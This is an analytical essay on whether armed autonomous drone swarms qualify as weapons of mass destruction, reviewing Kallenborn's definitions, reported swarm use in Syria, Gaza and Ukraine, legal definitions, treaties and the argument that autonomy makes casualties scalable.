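# Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and the casualty thresholds for catastrophic AI risk

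## What an armed autonomous drone swarm is

An armed autonomous drone swarm is a group of armed, uncrewed vehicles that share information, move by themselves and choose what to attack, without a person directing each one. The idea reached a wide public through *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, described the film's subject as small armed drones used by assassins and terrorists.

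The film lasts just under eight minutes and begins with a product launch. The head of an invented company shows an audience a drone that fits in his hand, recognises faces and carries an explosive charge, and the drone kills a mannequin. Later, groups of these drones kill activists and political leaders. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Russell explained how the film came about: he wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script and added the product launch, and the Future of Life Institute paid. The drone in the launch scene is entirely computer-generated. Russell presented the film in Geneva at the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons, at an event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to shortfil.ms' *Slaughterbots* (2017). By the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views, by the count of Kallenborn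 (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*

Russell made the film because he thought officials had misunderstood the danger. A senior US defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world as the machines do in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was worried about how many weapons an attacker could launch. He told Crowder that any autonomous weapon becomes a weapon of mass destruction by its very nature, "because you can launch as many as you want". An attacker could use human pilots for a few dozen drones, but would have to make tens of thousands autonomous. In the film, the manufacturer claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city, a line that Kallenborn repeated in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Some critics called the scenario unrealistic, as Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter* when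 the sequel came out. The defence analyst Paul Scharre wrote a detailed rebuttal of the film.

Russell's claim raises two questions. The first is whether drones that find and attack people by themselves could kill on the scale of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The second, which hardly anyone was asking in 2017, is whether such killing would reach the thresholds now used in AI policy. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the largest general-purpose AI models to plan for "catastrophic risks", which the laws define by a number of people killed or injured, or an amount of damage in dollars, together with a list of causes. AI companies such as OpenAI also publish their own safety frameworks, which list the dangers each company watches for in its models and the degree of harm at which it promises to act.

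### Moving, targeting and coordinating

Kallenborn, a consultant on uncrewed systems and on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, wrote his study for a US Air Force research centre to find out whether Russell was right. He first had to define a drone swarm, and his definitions are strict enough to test against real events.

He defines a drone as any uncrewed vehicle on land, at sea, in the air or in space, regardless of who or what steers it. Nearly every case in the debate concerns aircraft. Russell told Crowder that his team had used the word "drone" only because it had no better one, knowing that American officials reserve it for aircraft that a person flies remotely.

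Kallenborn divides autonomy into two abilities, and a weapon can have either without the other. A self-mobile weapon moves without a person steering it, and a self-targeting weapon picks what to attack. His example of a weapon that can pick targets but cannot move is South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret, on the border with North Korea. A drone that flies by itself to coordinates an officer has typed in can move but does not pick targets. Only the turret is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Kallenborn reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons with both abilities. To show why movement matters, he imagines a self-targeting turret on the Antarctic sea ice, where it threatens almost nobody but could reach a research station if it had wheels.

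A swarm adds coordination. Kallenborn defines it as several uncrewed vehicles or weapons that pursue a shared objective and change their behaviour on their own, based on what they communicate to one another. He sets no minimum size, and counts four boats in a US Navy test as a swarm. The members may be miles apart, and they may differ, with some carrying sensors and others weapons. If the group loses a member, the rest can adjust to fill the gap.

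This definition excludes what Kallenborn calls drones en masse, which do not communicate with one another and which people coordinate either live or through instructions programmed beforehand. He gives three reasons for the distinction. First, human attention limits the size of any group, but it limits drones en masse much more because people must do all the coordinating that a swarm does for itself. Second, the weak points differ. A swarm depends on the links between its members and on the algorithms that govern them, while drones en masse may instead depend on a connection to their operators. Third, a swarm is much harder to build. Kallenborn thought commercial drones adequate for use en masse, but he considered making them communicate and adjust to one another a significant technical challenge, especially for non-state groups.

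The limit on attention also links swarms to autonomous targeting. A swarm need not choose its own targets, because a person can approve each attack. Kallenborn expected this to become impractical as swarms grew, because no military could supply an operator for every attacking drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands. He and Russell both expect that in very large swarms, the machines will have to make the decision to kill.

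Military historians use "swarming" for an older tactic, attacking from all directions at once, which Mongol horsemen practised in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A drone swarm may or may not fight that way. "Swarm" also has a narrower meaning within the drone industry. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko, who heads the software company Swarmer, counts a group as a swarm only if every member knows everything about all the others and can decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. His definition would exclude a group that passes its data through a central hub, which Kallenborn's would allow. Kupriienko has a commercial reason to prefer a narrow definition, but both definitions centre on communication among the drones.

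Kallenborn defines an armed fully autonomous drone swarm as a group of drones that carry weapons, coordinate with one another, move by themselves and choose their own targets. He argues that such swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction because of the number of people they could kill and because they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

### Known cases

Most events that the press has called swarm attacks do not meet the coordination condition. The table shows how far public evidence supports each condition.

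| Case | Armed | Drones coordinate among themselves | Drones move by themselves | Drones choose their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light show, Winter Olympics, 2018 | No | No | Yes, on fixed paths | No |
| Russian bases in Syria, January 2018 | Yes | No sign of it | Apparently, on fixed paths | No sign of it |
| Abqaiq, Saudi Arabia, September 2019 | Yes | No sign of it | Apparently, on fixed paths | No sign of it |
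| Gaza, May 2021 | Reportedly | Reportedly | Reportedly | Not established |
| Russian salvos against Ukraine | Yes | No public evidence | Yes, mostly on assigned routes | Generally not |
| Groups running Swarmer's software, Ukraine | Yes | Yes, in small groups | Yes | No, a person decides |
| Group-controlled cargo drones, Ukraine, 2026 | No | No, software plans all the routes | Yes, until the last minutes | No |
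| Reported test near Bakhmut, Ukraine, 2024 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, by a developer's account |

Kallenborn misclassifies the light show at the 2018 Winter Games, in which a thousand drones drew the Olympic rings, a dove and a snowboarder. He cites it as an example of the complex behaviour that communication makes possible in a swarm. Designers of such shows normally compute every flight path beforehand, and each aircraft keeps to its own path whatever its neighbours do, which makes them drones en masse by his own definition. His article for the Modern War Institute repeats the mistake when it uses Intel's shows, which grew from 100 drones in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, to illustrate how easily swarms, rather than drones en masse, scale up. Better evidence for swarms is a US Defense Department test in which 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively, though it used only about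 a twentieth as many aircraft as Intel's largest show.

In January 2018, a group of crude drones carrying bombs attacked Russian forces in Syria. Kallenborn's study says 13 drones attacked two bases, while his shorter article says ten drones attacked one base. He does not explain the difference. The Russian military claimed to have stopped every drone without injuries. The Free Alawite Movement claimed responsibility and said it had destroyed an air-defence missile launcher worth some $400 million, but Kallenborn could not confirm the launcher's destruction. He classes the raid as drones en masse and, writing in May 2020, called it at best the only real-world example.

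In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil-processing plant and Khurais oil field. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, and the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. The targets were fixed installations, which an attacker can choose long in advance, and no public evidence shows that the drones exchanged information in flight. A high number of drone attacks does not show that a group uses swarms either. By Kallenborn's figures, the Islamic State group carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle of Mosul, without any known use of a swarm.

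Israel's operation in Gaza in May 2021 is the earliest serious candidate for the use of a drone swarm in combat. Press reports that summer described groups of small drones that shared information to find Hamas fighters and help strike them, and some called it the first such use. Israel has published little about how the drones divided the work. The reports don't establish that the drones, rather than soldiers, decided whom to attack. The drones may well have been a swarm, but there is no ground for calling them fully autonomous.

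Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine are far larger and easier to classify. Russia makes thousands of one-way Shahed-type drones a month, according to Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (Militarnyi, 2026), and attacks with hundreds of drones are now routine. Veselov does not class these attacks as swarms, because individual drones generally follow assigned routes and he finds no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses or reorganise themselves in response to what they detect. Some may relay communications for others during complex raids, which he thinks is worth watching because a swarm would need something similar. He does not call Ukraine's operation Spiderweb a swarm either. In that operation, 117 drones struck Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, but people had coordinated the attack over 18 months of preparation.

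The groups of drones that Ukraine flies with Swarmer's software best fit the term "swarm." In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article republished by To Vima as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, reported that Ukraine had made swarm attacks for much of the previous year, the first known routine use of the technology in combat. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* reports that the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when.

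These groups are small. Firstpost reported that they usually had three drones, with a maximum of eight in combat and 25 in tests. Nearly a year later, Militarnyi still described their combat use as tactical and far short of the hundreds of aircraft needed for strategic importance. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* as developers of such systems, credit Swarmer's software with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That total does not separate attacks by coordinated groups from missions in which the software helped in some other way, so it is not a count of swarm attacks.

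Observers disagree about whether to call even these groups swarms. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, did not consider them a full-scale swarm in the strictest sense. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, drones that communicate and coordinate independently are at an early experimental stage. The dispute is mostly about size and maturity. Kallenborn's definition sets no minimum number of drones, so three drones meet it if they divide an attack among themselves without a person assigning the parts.

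### Who chooses the target

Swarmer's groups therefore meet every condition but one. Fink and Westlake describe a system in which software works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, but the operator studies the images, confirms the target and decides whether to attack, so a person still chooses the target. Militarnyi describes a looser arrangement, in which the operator defines the mission and a target area, and the drones divide reconnaissance and strike roles without a separate command for every decision. If the operator only outlines an area and leaves the drones to find something in it to attack, the drones choose the target. Accounts of Swarmer's system mostly agree that a person decides whether to use lethal force, though Fink and Westlake are not neutral, since they build systems of this kind and are urging NATO to adopt them.

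In drones that fly alone, software also does much of the flying but little of the target selection. Kollen Post, in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, described a common feature that keeps a drone on its target after the pilot marks it on a screen. Post saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select targets, given how long they fly over Russian cities. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes AI vision modules for drones, told Post that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that deploying it on a large scale was a different challenge. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* similarly found in 2025 that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently from start to finish.

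Developments in 2026 have mainly raised the number of drones per person. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns five bomber drones to a single operator to save manpower. In November the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described cargo flights in which an operator marks an area on a map, software plans collision-free routes for the whole group, and the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The planning is central and the load is cargo, so these flights are neither a swarm nor an attack, but they ease the shortage of human attention that Kallenborn expected to push armies towards autonomy.

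How much the remaining person decides is harder to establish. Military writers describe a human as "in the loop" if they approve each attack, "on the loop" if they supervise and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if they do neither. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* raises the possibility that approval becomes a formality when there are more targets than any operator can review and engagements move faster than people can react. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will end human targeting entirely.

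By one account, such a swarm has already been used once. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarising the interview, reported that two Russian soldiers were killed. The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. The deaths were inferred from later flights by other drones over the area, which led people to conclude that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

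The evidence is thin because it comes from one man in the defence industry, speaking two years later. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), pointed out that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and that the country officially fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement. There was a similar claim about Libya in 2021, when a UN panel of experts wrote that Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone or were choosing targets at the time. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported that a Swedish drone chose and bombed its own target in 2026, but this was a test with a single aircraft that relied on a map drawn by a person.

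Mako calls the ten quadcopters a small swarm, but nothing in his account shows them communicating with one another. If Kokhanovskyy's story is true, they were ten autonomous weapons operating side by side. Kallenborn has no good term for such a case, in which people did not plan each drone's actions and the drones, as far as anyone has reported, did not coordinate. No confirmed attack meets all four conditions, and this unconfirmed one would not meet them either.

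For Russell's claim, though, coordination matters much less than each drone's ability to choose a target. If each drone can find and attack someone without a pilot, an attack can grow from ten drones to ten thousand without coordination, with some waste when several attack the same person. Kallenborn accepted this point, writing that his conclusion about swarms implies that any autonomous weapon capable of causing mass casualties could count as a weapon of mass destruction.

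## What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

Whether Kallenborn is right depends on what a weapon of mass destruction is, and governments have never settled on one meaning. Seth Carus, a scholar at the US National Defense University, found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. As Kallenborn reports, they fall into six groups:

- nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (NBC)
- the same three plus radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion (CBRN)
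- CBRN weapons plus high explosives (CBRNE)
- CBRN weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people
- any weapons that cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people
- weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which may include other means of massive disruption, such as cyberattacks

Kallenborn reduces these definitions to two families, those that list types of weapons and those that go by a weapon's effect. The fourth group uses both criteria, so a weapon must be on the list and also be very destructive.

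A swarm carrying conventional explosives does not qualify as a weapon of mass destruction under an NBC or CBRN list, however many people it kills. If the list includes high explosives, a single drone carrying one bomb qualifies. Under a definition based on effect, whether a swarm qualifies depends on the death toll, but hardly any of these definitions specify a number.

US agencies tend to choose the definition that suits their work. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the Departments of Defense and State concentrate on nuclear weapons and a set list of chemical and biological agents. The FBI includes high explosives and any chemical or biological substance used to harm people. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in Franklin (2019), *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, requires a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon "capable of a high order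 of destruction or causing mass casualties", and excludes the means of delivery where it can be separated from the weapon. If a drone sprayed nerve agent over a crowd, the Pentagon would count the agent, but not the drone, as a weapon of mass destruction.

### The United Nations definition

The UN's definition also combines type and effect, but its list is open-ended. It covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons named.

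The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted this definition in a resolution of 12 August 1948, because it needed to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. Kallenborn wrongly says that the General Assembly passed it in 1946. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy and asked it how to eliminate atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but did not say what those other weapons were. The Assembly reaffirmed the definition in 1977, with "might have" in place of "have" in the clause on future weapons.

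Anyone who wants to bring drone swarms under the UN definition has to rely on that clause. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer and member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, relies on it in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* to argue that a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction once it is large enough to match CBRN weapons in destructive capability, whatever munitions it carries. On this view, a small cluster of drones would not count. Even if it carried a chemical agent, it would only be a vehicle for the agent, which is also the Pentagon's view.

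Viveros Álvarez concedes that nobody has fixed how much destruction a weapon must cause to qualify, and looks to two opinions by judges of the International Court of Justice. In 1996 Judge Shahabuddeen objected to nuclear weapons partly because a single use could "kill millions". In 2016 Judge Cançado Trindade wrote that weapons of mass destruction cause unnecessary suffering and that their effects cannot be confined to military targets. Both judges were dissenting, so neither opinion is a ruling of the court. Shahabuddeen's standard would also be far too high for a general definition. Kallenborn puts the deaths from chemical weapons in all of the First World War at about 90,000, so no chemical attack in history has come close to killing millions.

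### A drone in an American court

US criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction with a list broad enough to include a home-made bomb. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2012) makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. Offenders face any prison term up to life, and can be sentenced to death if someone dies. The definition covers weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, as well as "any destructive device", a firearms-law term that includes bombs, grenades and mines. The section sets no minimum size for a bomb and does not require that the attack kill anyone. In 2015 a jury convicted Dzhokhar Tsarnaev under this section for the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people.

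Federal prosecutors have since applied the section to a drone. On 2 November 2024, FBI agents arrested Skyler Philippi, a Tennessee man, as he prepared to attack an electrical substation in Nashville. *Man pleads guilty to charges that he meant to blow up*, an Associated Press report (Mattise, 2025), described him as having ties to white nationalist groups. *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2025) gives the fullest account. Philippi had told an informant that attacks on several substations would "shock the system". He planned to fly a drone carrying explosives into one, and ordered the explosives from undercover FBI employees posing as accomplices. When agents arrested him, the drone was powered up beside what he believed was a live bomb.

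*Criminal Complaint* (DeFeo, 2024), the FBI's initial filing in the case, charged Philippi with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, under section 2332a(a), and attempting to destroy an energy facility. He pleaded guilty to both on 9 September 2025. The maximum sentence is life in prison, and the court set sentencing for 8 January 2026.

The first charge fell under section 2332a because of the bomb, and Philippi would have faced the same charge if he had planned to carry it to the substation by hand instead of by drone. Months earlier he had told another informant that he wanted to commit a mass shooting at a YMCA. If he had done that with an ordinary rifle, he would not have used a weapon of mass destruction under the statute, however many people he killed, because such a rifle is not a destructive device.

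A single armed drone can therefore be a weapon of mass destruction in an American court, but it does not count as one in arms control, because it carries no CBRN agent and its effect is not comparable to an atomic bomb's. The Nashville conviction is not evidence for Russell's claim, which was about tens of thousands of drones.

### Ricin, airliners and firebombs

Three historical cases show where the two kinds of definition go wrong. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a pellet of ricin, a plant toxin. On most lists a ricin weapon counts as a weapon of mass destruction because it uses a toxin, but this one killed one man, so its effect was closer to a pistol's.

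Kallenborn argues against the UN definition using the Markov case. If a pellet that kills one person counts as a chemical or biological weapon, he argues, then weapons "comparable in destructive effect" must include everything from handguns to tanks, and the term becomes useless. This reading is uncharitable, because the drafters named the atomic bomb first and were presumably thinking of the worst that chemical and biological weapons can do. Still, the case shows that the listed weapons differ enormously in how much harm they do.

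The airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001 raise the opposite problem, because they killed almost 3,000 people but no standard list includes aircraft. A definition based on effects would include them, but Kallenborn points out that it would also include chemical plants, because an attacker could release the gases stored there. He thinks this goes too far, since a chemical plant is not inherently a weapon. American prosecutors charged Zacarias Moussaoui with conspiring to use weapons of mass destruction, on the theory that the airliners were meant to serve as missiles and bombs. He pleaded guilty in 2005.

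The hardest case is the firebombing of cities in the Second World War. Most estimates put the death toll of the American raid on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 at 80,000 to 100,000. Kallenborn's range for the civilians killed at Hiroshima is 70,000 to 126,000. A definition based on effect would group the two attacks together, while one based on weapon type would separate them because the Tokyo raid used conventional weapons. The UN's clause on future weapons does not cover incendiary bombs, which were already in use in 1948.

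The firebombing of Tokyo is the closest precedent for a drone swarm attack on a city. About 300 aircraft dropped a vast number of small incendiaries, none of which could have done much harm alone. Anyone who excludes firebombing from weapons of mass destruction because the harm came from the number of weapons rather than their type has the same reason to exclude drone swarms.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whom Kallenborn quotes, wrote that conventional bombing "need not be as indiscriminate" as it was at Dresden and Tokyo, whereas indiscriminate killing seems inherent in the idea of a weapon of mass destruction. The crews over Tokyo could have used the same aircraft against a military target. Coady's distinction depends on what a weapon can be used for rather than how it was once used. Kallenborn builds on this idea in his own approach.

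### Kallenborn's three tests

Kallenborn thinks neither lists of weapons nor definitions by effect can settle what counts as a weapon of mass destruction. A list gives no basis for deciding whether to add a new weapon, and a definition by effect covers too many weapons. He instead identifies three reasons why scholars and officials treat these weapons as a separate class, and turns them into tests.

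One test of a weapon of mass destruction is the degree of harm it can cause. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons can easily cause mass casualties, and chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million in the First World War. Kallenborn argues that swarms pass this test because they can grow, and that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would meet virtually any threshold. He concedes that swarms are less lethal than the traditional weapons and that, when he wrote in 2020, there were no real cases to judge from. He also accepts that a swarm with one lightly armed drone would be no threat on this scale, but he doesn't think this affects the classification, since almost any weapon of mass destruction can be made trivially small.

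*Morality.* The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Kallenborn argues that an attacker using weapons of mass destruction can't keep civilian deaths to a minimum, because wind carries gas and germs beyond the target and a nuclear blast is too large. Most swarms do not have this problem. An unarmed swarm is not a weapon, and if people choose the targets of an armed one, he sees no moral difference between it and any other long-range munition. The exception is the armed, fully autonomous swarm, which he thinks cannot yet tell civilians from soldiers well enough.

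Drone swarms are not weapons of mass destruction if the category is defined by how a weapon kills. Conventional weapons kill by impact or blast, while weapons of mass destruction kill by disease, poisoning or radiation. The harm from weapons of mass destruction may last for days or years after an attack, and protection requires special equipment, such as respirators, vaccines and radiation detectors. Drones are a new way to deliver conventional bombs and bullets, and making a swarm autonomous does not change how those weapons kill.

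The table gives Kallenborn's scores, with the traditional weapons for comparison.

| Weapon | Degree of harm | Morality | Method of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Radiological | Fails | Not scored separately | Passes |
| Unarmed swarm | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Armed swarm, people choose targets | Passes if large enough | Fails | Fails |
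| Armed fully autonomous swarm | Passes if large enough | Passes for now | Fails |

Kallenborn concludes that only the armed fully autonomous swarm qualifies, because it passes the tests of harm and morality. He does not say how many tests a weapon must pass, or why failing the test of method of action does not matter. He also keeps radiological weapons in the category, even though he says they do not cause mass casualties as easily as the other weapons in it. If a weapon can fail either the harm test or the method test and still qualify, the tests are closer to a list of common features than to a definition.

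Kallenborn's three tests also admit weapons that are not usually called weapons of mass destruction. Anti-personnel mines kill soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, and an army can lay as many as it can afford. By his reasoning about swarms, enough mines would meet the tests for both harm and morality. He could reply that mines stay where soldiers put them, since he stresses that autonomous weapons can wander into civilian areas, but mobility is not one of the tests.

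His conclusion also depends on software remaining bad at telling civilians from soldiers, and he grants that future technology may reduce the problem. If it did, a software update would take the drones out of the category, which it could not do for any other weapon of mass destruction, even though the same drones with the same bombs could still kill just as many people.

Viveros Álvarez avoids this difficulty by making size decisive, arguing that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands, so any very large swarm will be indiscriminate even if a person is nominally in charge. The two largely agree in practice, because Kallenborn also expects very large swarms to choose their own targets. They would disagree about a swarm of thousands whose operators approved every attack.

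### What swarms would be useful for

Kallenborn also considers whether swarms could fill four roles for which states and terrorists have wanted weapons of mass destruction: deterring an enemy, killing large numbers of people, carrying out assassinations, and keeping opposing forces out of an area. He rates swarms as potentially very effective for mass killing, especially against unprotected people, but rates them much lower in the other roles.

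Drone swarms would make poor strategic deterrents. A threat deters only if the enemy believes the state can carry it out, so a deterrent has to be reliable. Defenders can counter a swarm with many kinds of conventional weapons and with electronic attack, but they have little protection against a nuclear strike. A government that relied on a swarm for its survival could not be sure that enough drones would get through.

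This sets swarms apart from nuclear weapons but not from other weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn himself says that only nuclear weapons are particularly effective deterrents. The effects of chemical and biological weapons depend on wind, temperature and humidity, and they rarely kill as many people as they could in theory. Victims of a biological attack may show no symptoms for days. A swarm would do its damage sooner, and a state could send a few drones as a warning or many against a city. Kallenborn thinks this would give a government more control over how a crisis escalates.

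*Slaughterbots* popularized the idea of assassination by drone swarm, but Kallenborn doubts that states would choose large swarms for it. The victim would probably see them coming, and any downed drone could reveal who had sent it. A single drone is much stealthier. Some attackers may not mind exposure, such as a government already at war or a terrorist group that wants publicity. A swarm can keep forces out of an area only while its drones have power, and small drones run on batteries.

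### The case for dropping the term

With so many definitions in circulation, some scholars would abandon the term "weapons of mass destruction" altogether. They argue that it lumps together weapons, such as nerve agents and hydrogen bombs, that work on different physical principles, differ greatly in destructiveness and call for different policies. They also fear that a government that wants to intervene abroad could speak of "WMD" and let the public imagine a nuclear attack when the actual threat is a stock of gas shells.

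Kallenborn replies that the alternatives have the same faults. He argues that "CBRN" also groups unlike weapons under one name, that politicians could exploit it just as easily, and that it doesn't help in deciding whether a new weapon belongs. He is right about the last point, but everyone can tell what is on a list, an advantage he mentions only briefly. That matters in law, and most AI laws and company safety frameworks use the CBRN list.

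Kallenborn's reply on political misuse is less convincing. He relies on a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, taken during the Syrian civil war, in which only 17 percent of respondents thought the United States should be involved militarily. Support rose to 63 percent if Syria's government used chemical weapons on its own people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of them. Since the words "chemical weapons" were enough to change people's minds, Kallenborn considers the worry about "WMD" unfounded. The poll shows that Americans took chemical weapons very seriously, but it did not test whether the term "WMD" would have alarmed them more.

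War on the Rocks suggests that other terms might work better than "weapon of mass destruction", and argues that officials cannot communicate coherently when they mean different things by the same term.

### What the label would change

If states agreed that some drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction, a few treaties that restrict such weapons without defining them would immediately apply to those swarms. Kallenborn identifies three. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone, which could affect underwater drones designed to lie in wait there. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans them from the Moon and other celestial bodies. Kallenborn mentions only that part, but the treaty also forbids placing them in orbit around the Earth. The third, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, extended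 the ban to weapons that complete only part of an orbit, but it expired in 2009, more than ten years before he wrote.

A state could build the aerial swarms that worry Russell, station them on land and send them against a city without breaching either of the two remaining treaties. The agreements that do restrict weapons of mass destruction would not apply either, because each covers a specific type of weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with chemical weapons. Viveros Álvarez also cites Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but its binding paragraphs cover only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The resolution therefore already applies to drones specially designed to carry such weapons, but it would not apply to swarms with ordinary explosives even if they were called weapons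 of mass destruction.

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not create a new war crime either. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, does not criminalise weapons of mass destruction as a category. Its provision on inherently indiscriminate weapons covers only those listed in an annex, and states have never agreed on that list. A commander who sent a swarm against civilians could still face prosecution, because attacking civilians is a crime with any weapon.

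The label's effects would therefore be mostly political. Viveros Álvarez hopes its stigma would discourage states from using swarms and build support for a ban. Kallenborn expects the label to strengthen the case for new arms control treaties and make outside powers more willing to intervene in a war where swarms kill civilians. His example of intervention, Syria, gives mixed support. In 2012 President Obama warned that the use of chemical weapons there would change his view of American involvement, but he did not intervene. President Trump ordered strikes in April 2018, after further chemical attacks.

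States can also ban a weapon without classing it as a weapon of mass destruction. They prohibited anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 because both harmed civilians.

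## The argument that swarms could reach any death toll

Kallenborn's claim that a large enough swarm would pass any threshold for mass casualties builds on Russell's remark that an attacker can launch as many autonomous weapons as he wants. Several writers have made versions of the same argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomy removes the need for one operator per weapon.
2. Manufacturers can make the drones cheaply and in very large numbers.
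3. Enough of the drones would reach people.
4. Someone willing to use them this way could obtain them.
5. So a few people could cause any number of deaths they chose.

Premises 1 and 2 are about whether the number of drones can keep growing. Premises 3 and 4 are about defences and access, which decide whether many drones would kill many people.

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark put most weight on premise 1 in their January 2018 reply to Scharre's criticism of *Slaughterbots*. Aguirre and Tegmark are physicists who helped found the Future of Life Institute, and Conn worked there. The four argued that if nobody has to supervise each weapon, a small group can launch an essentially unlimited number, and they called autonomous weapons potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought this followed from autonomy itself, whatever the weapon's design. They also defended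 the other premises. According to Turchin's paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, from about 2018, they argued that states may have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could get hold of many drones.

Kallenborn's version is the most general. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that it does not matter whether a definition of mass destruction requires one thousand casualties or two thousand, because a bigger swarm can always exceed the number. Ninety-five countries already had military drones, and shops sold basic ones. He thought that turning drones into a swarm required only software and hardware for sharing information, and the money to develop and acquire them. He does not claim that a few people could build such a swarm. His conclusion is about what a swarm can do, so it would hold even if only a large state could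 build one.

The most recent version comes from Choussat (2026), who researches the geopolitics of advanced AI at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In a July essay, he argued that the contest between drones and counter-drone defences is making drones steadily more autonomous, and that states are likely to create a new class of weapon of mass destruction by small steps. His most original point is that killing civilians indiscriminately takes much less autonomy than fighting an army, so drones could be ready for massacres before they are ready for battle. He believes that ethics and military priorities now constrain such weapons more than engineering does, and expects cheap swarms to become universally available eventually. He considers it less important whether that takes five years or fifteen than whether governments prepare.

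### What pilots limit

Most of the small drones that attack soldiers in Ukraine have a pilot each. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and steers it over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, though software may take over for the last part of the flight. A pilot can fly only one drone at a time, so the number of trained pilots on duty limits how many drones can attack at once.

The number of pilots limits the size of a single, sudden attack on a city or a crowd, which is the attack that Russell and his colleagues had in mind. It does not limit how many drones an army can use in a year, because the same pilots fly day after day.

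Kallenborn argues that a growing swarm would overload its operators even if software did the flying and they only had to approve each attack. Each operator would have to follow data from many distant sensors while watching for enemy action, and overworked operators respond slowly. If the drones differed in size and weapons, the operator would have even more to think about. An army could add operators, but it would lose the savings that made a swarm attractive. He also cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in focus groups showed signs of burnout. Those operators worked in crews that flew one large aircraft at a time, so the study is better evidence that the job is stressful than that one person cannot supervise many drones.

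Armies have begun to assign more drones to each person, but still far too few for the argument to hold. Lasar's Group uses one operator for every five bomber drones, a ratio at which an attack with 10,000 drones would need 2,000 operators. If one person could run 25 drones, the largest group that Swarmer was reported to have tested by September 2025, the same attack would need 400 operators, which is still a military unit rather than a few people. Premise 1 therefore requires drones that can carry out individual attacks without an operator.

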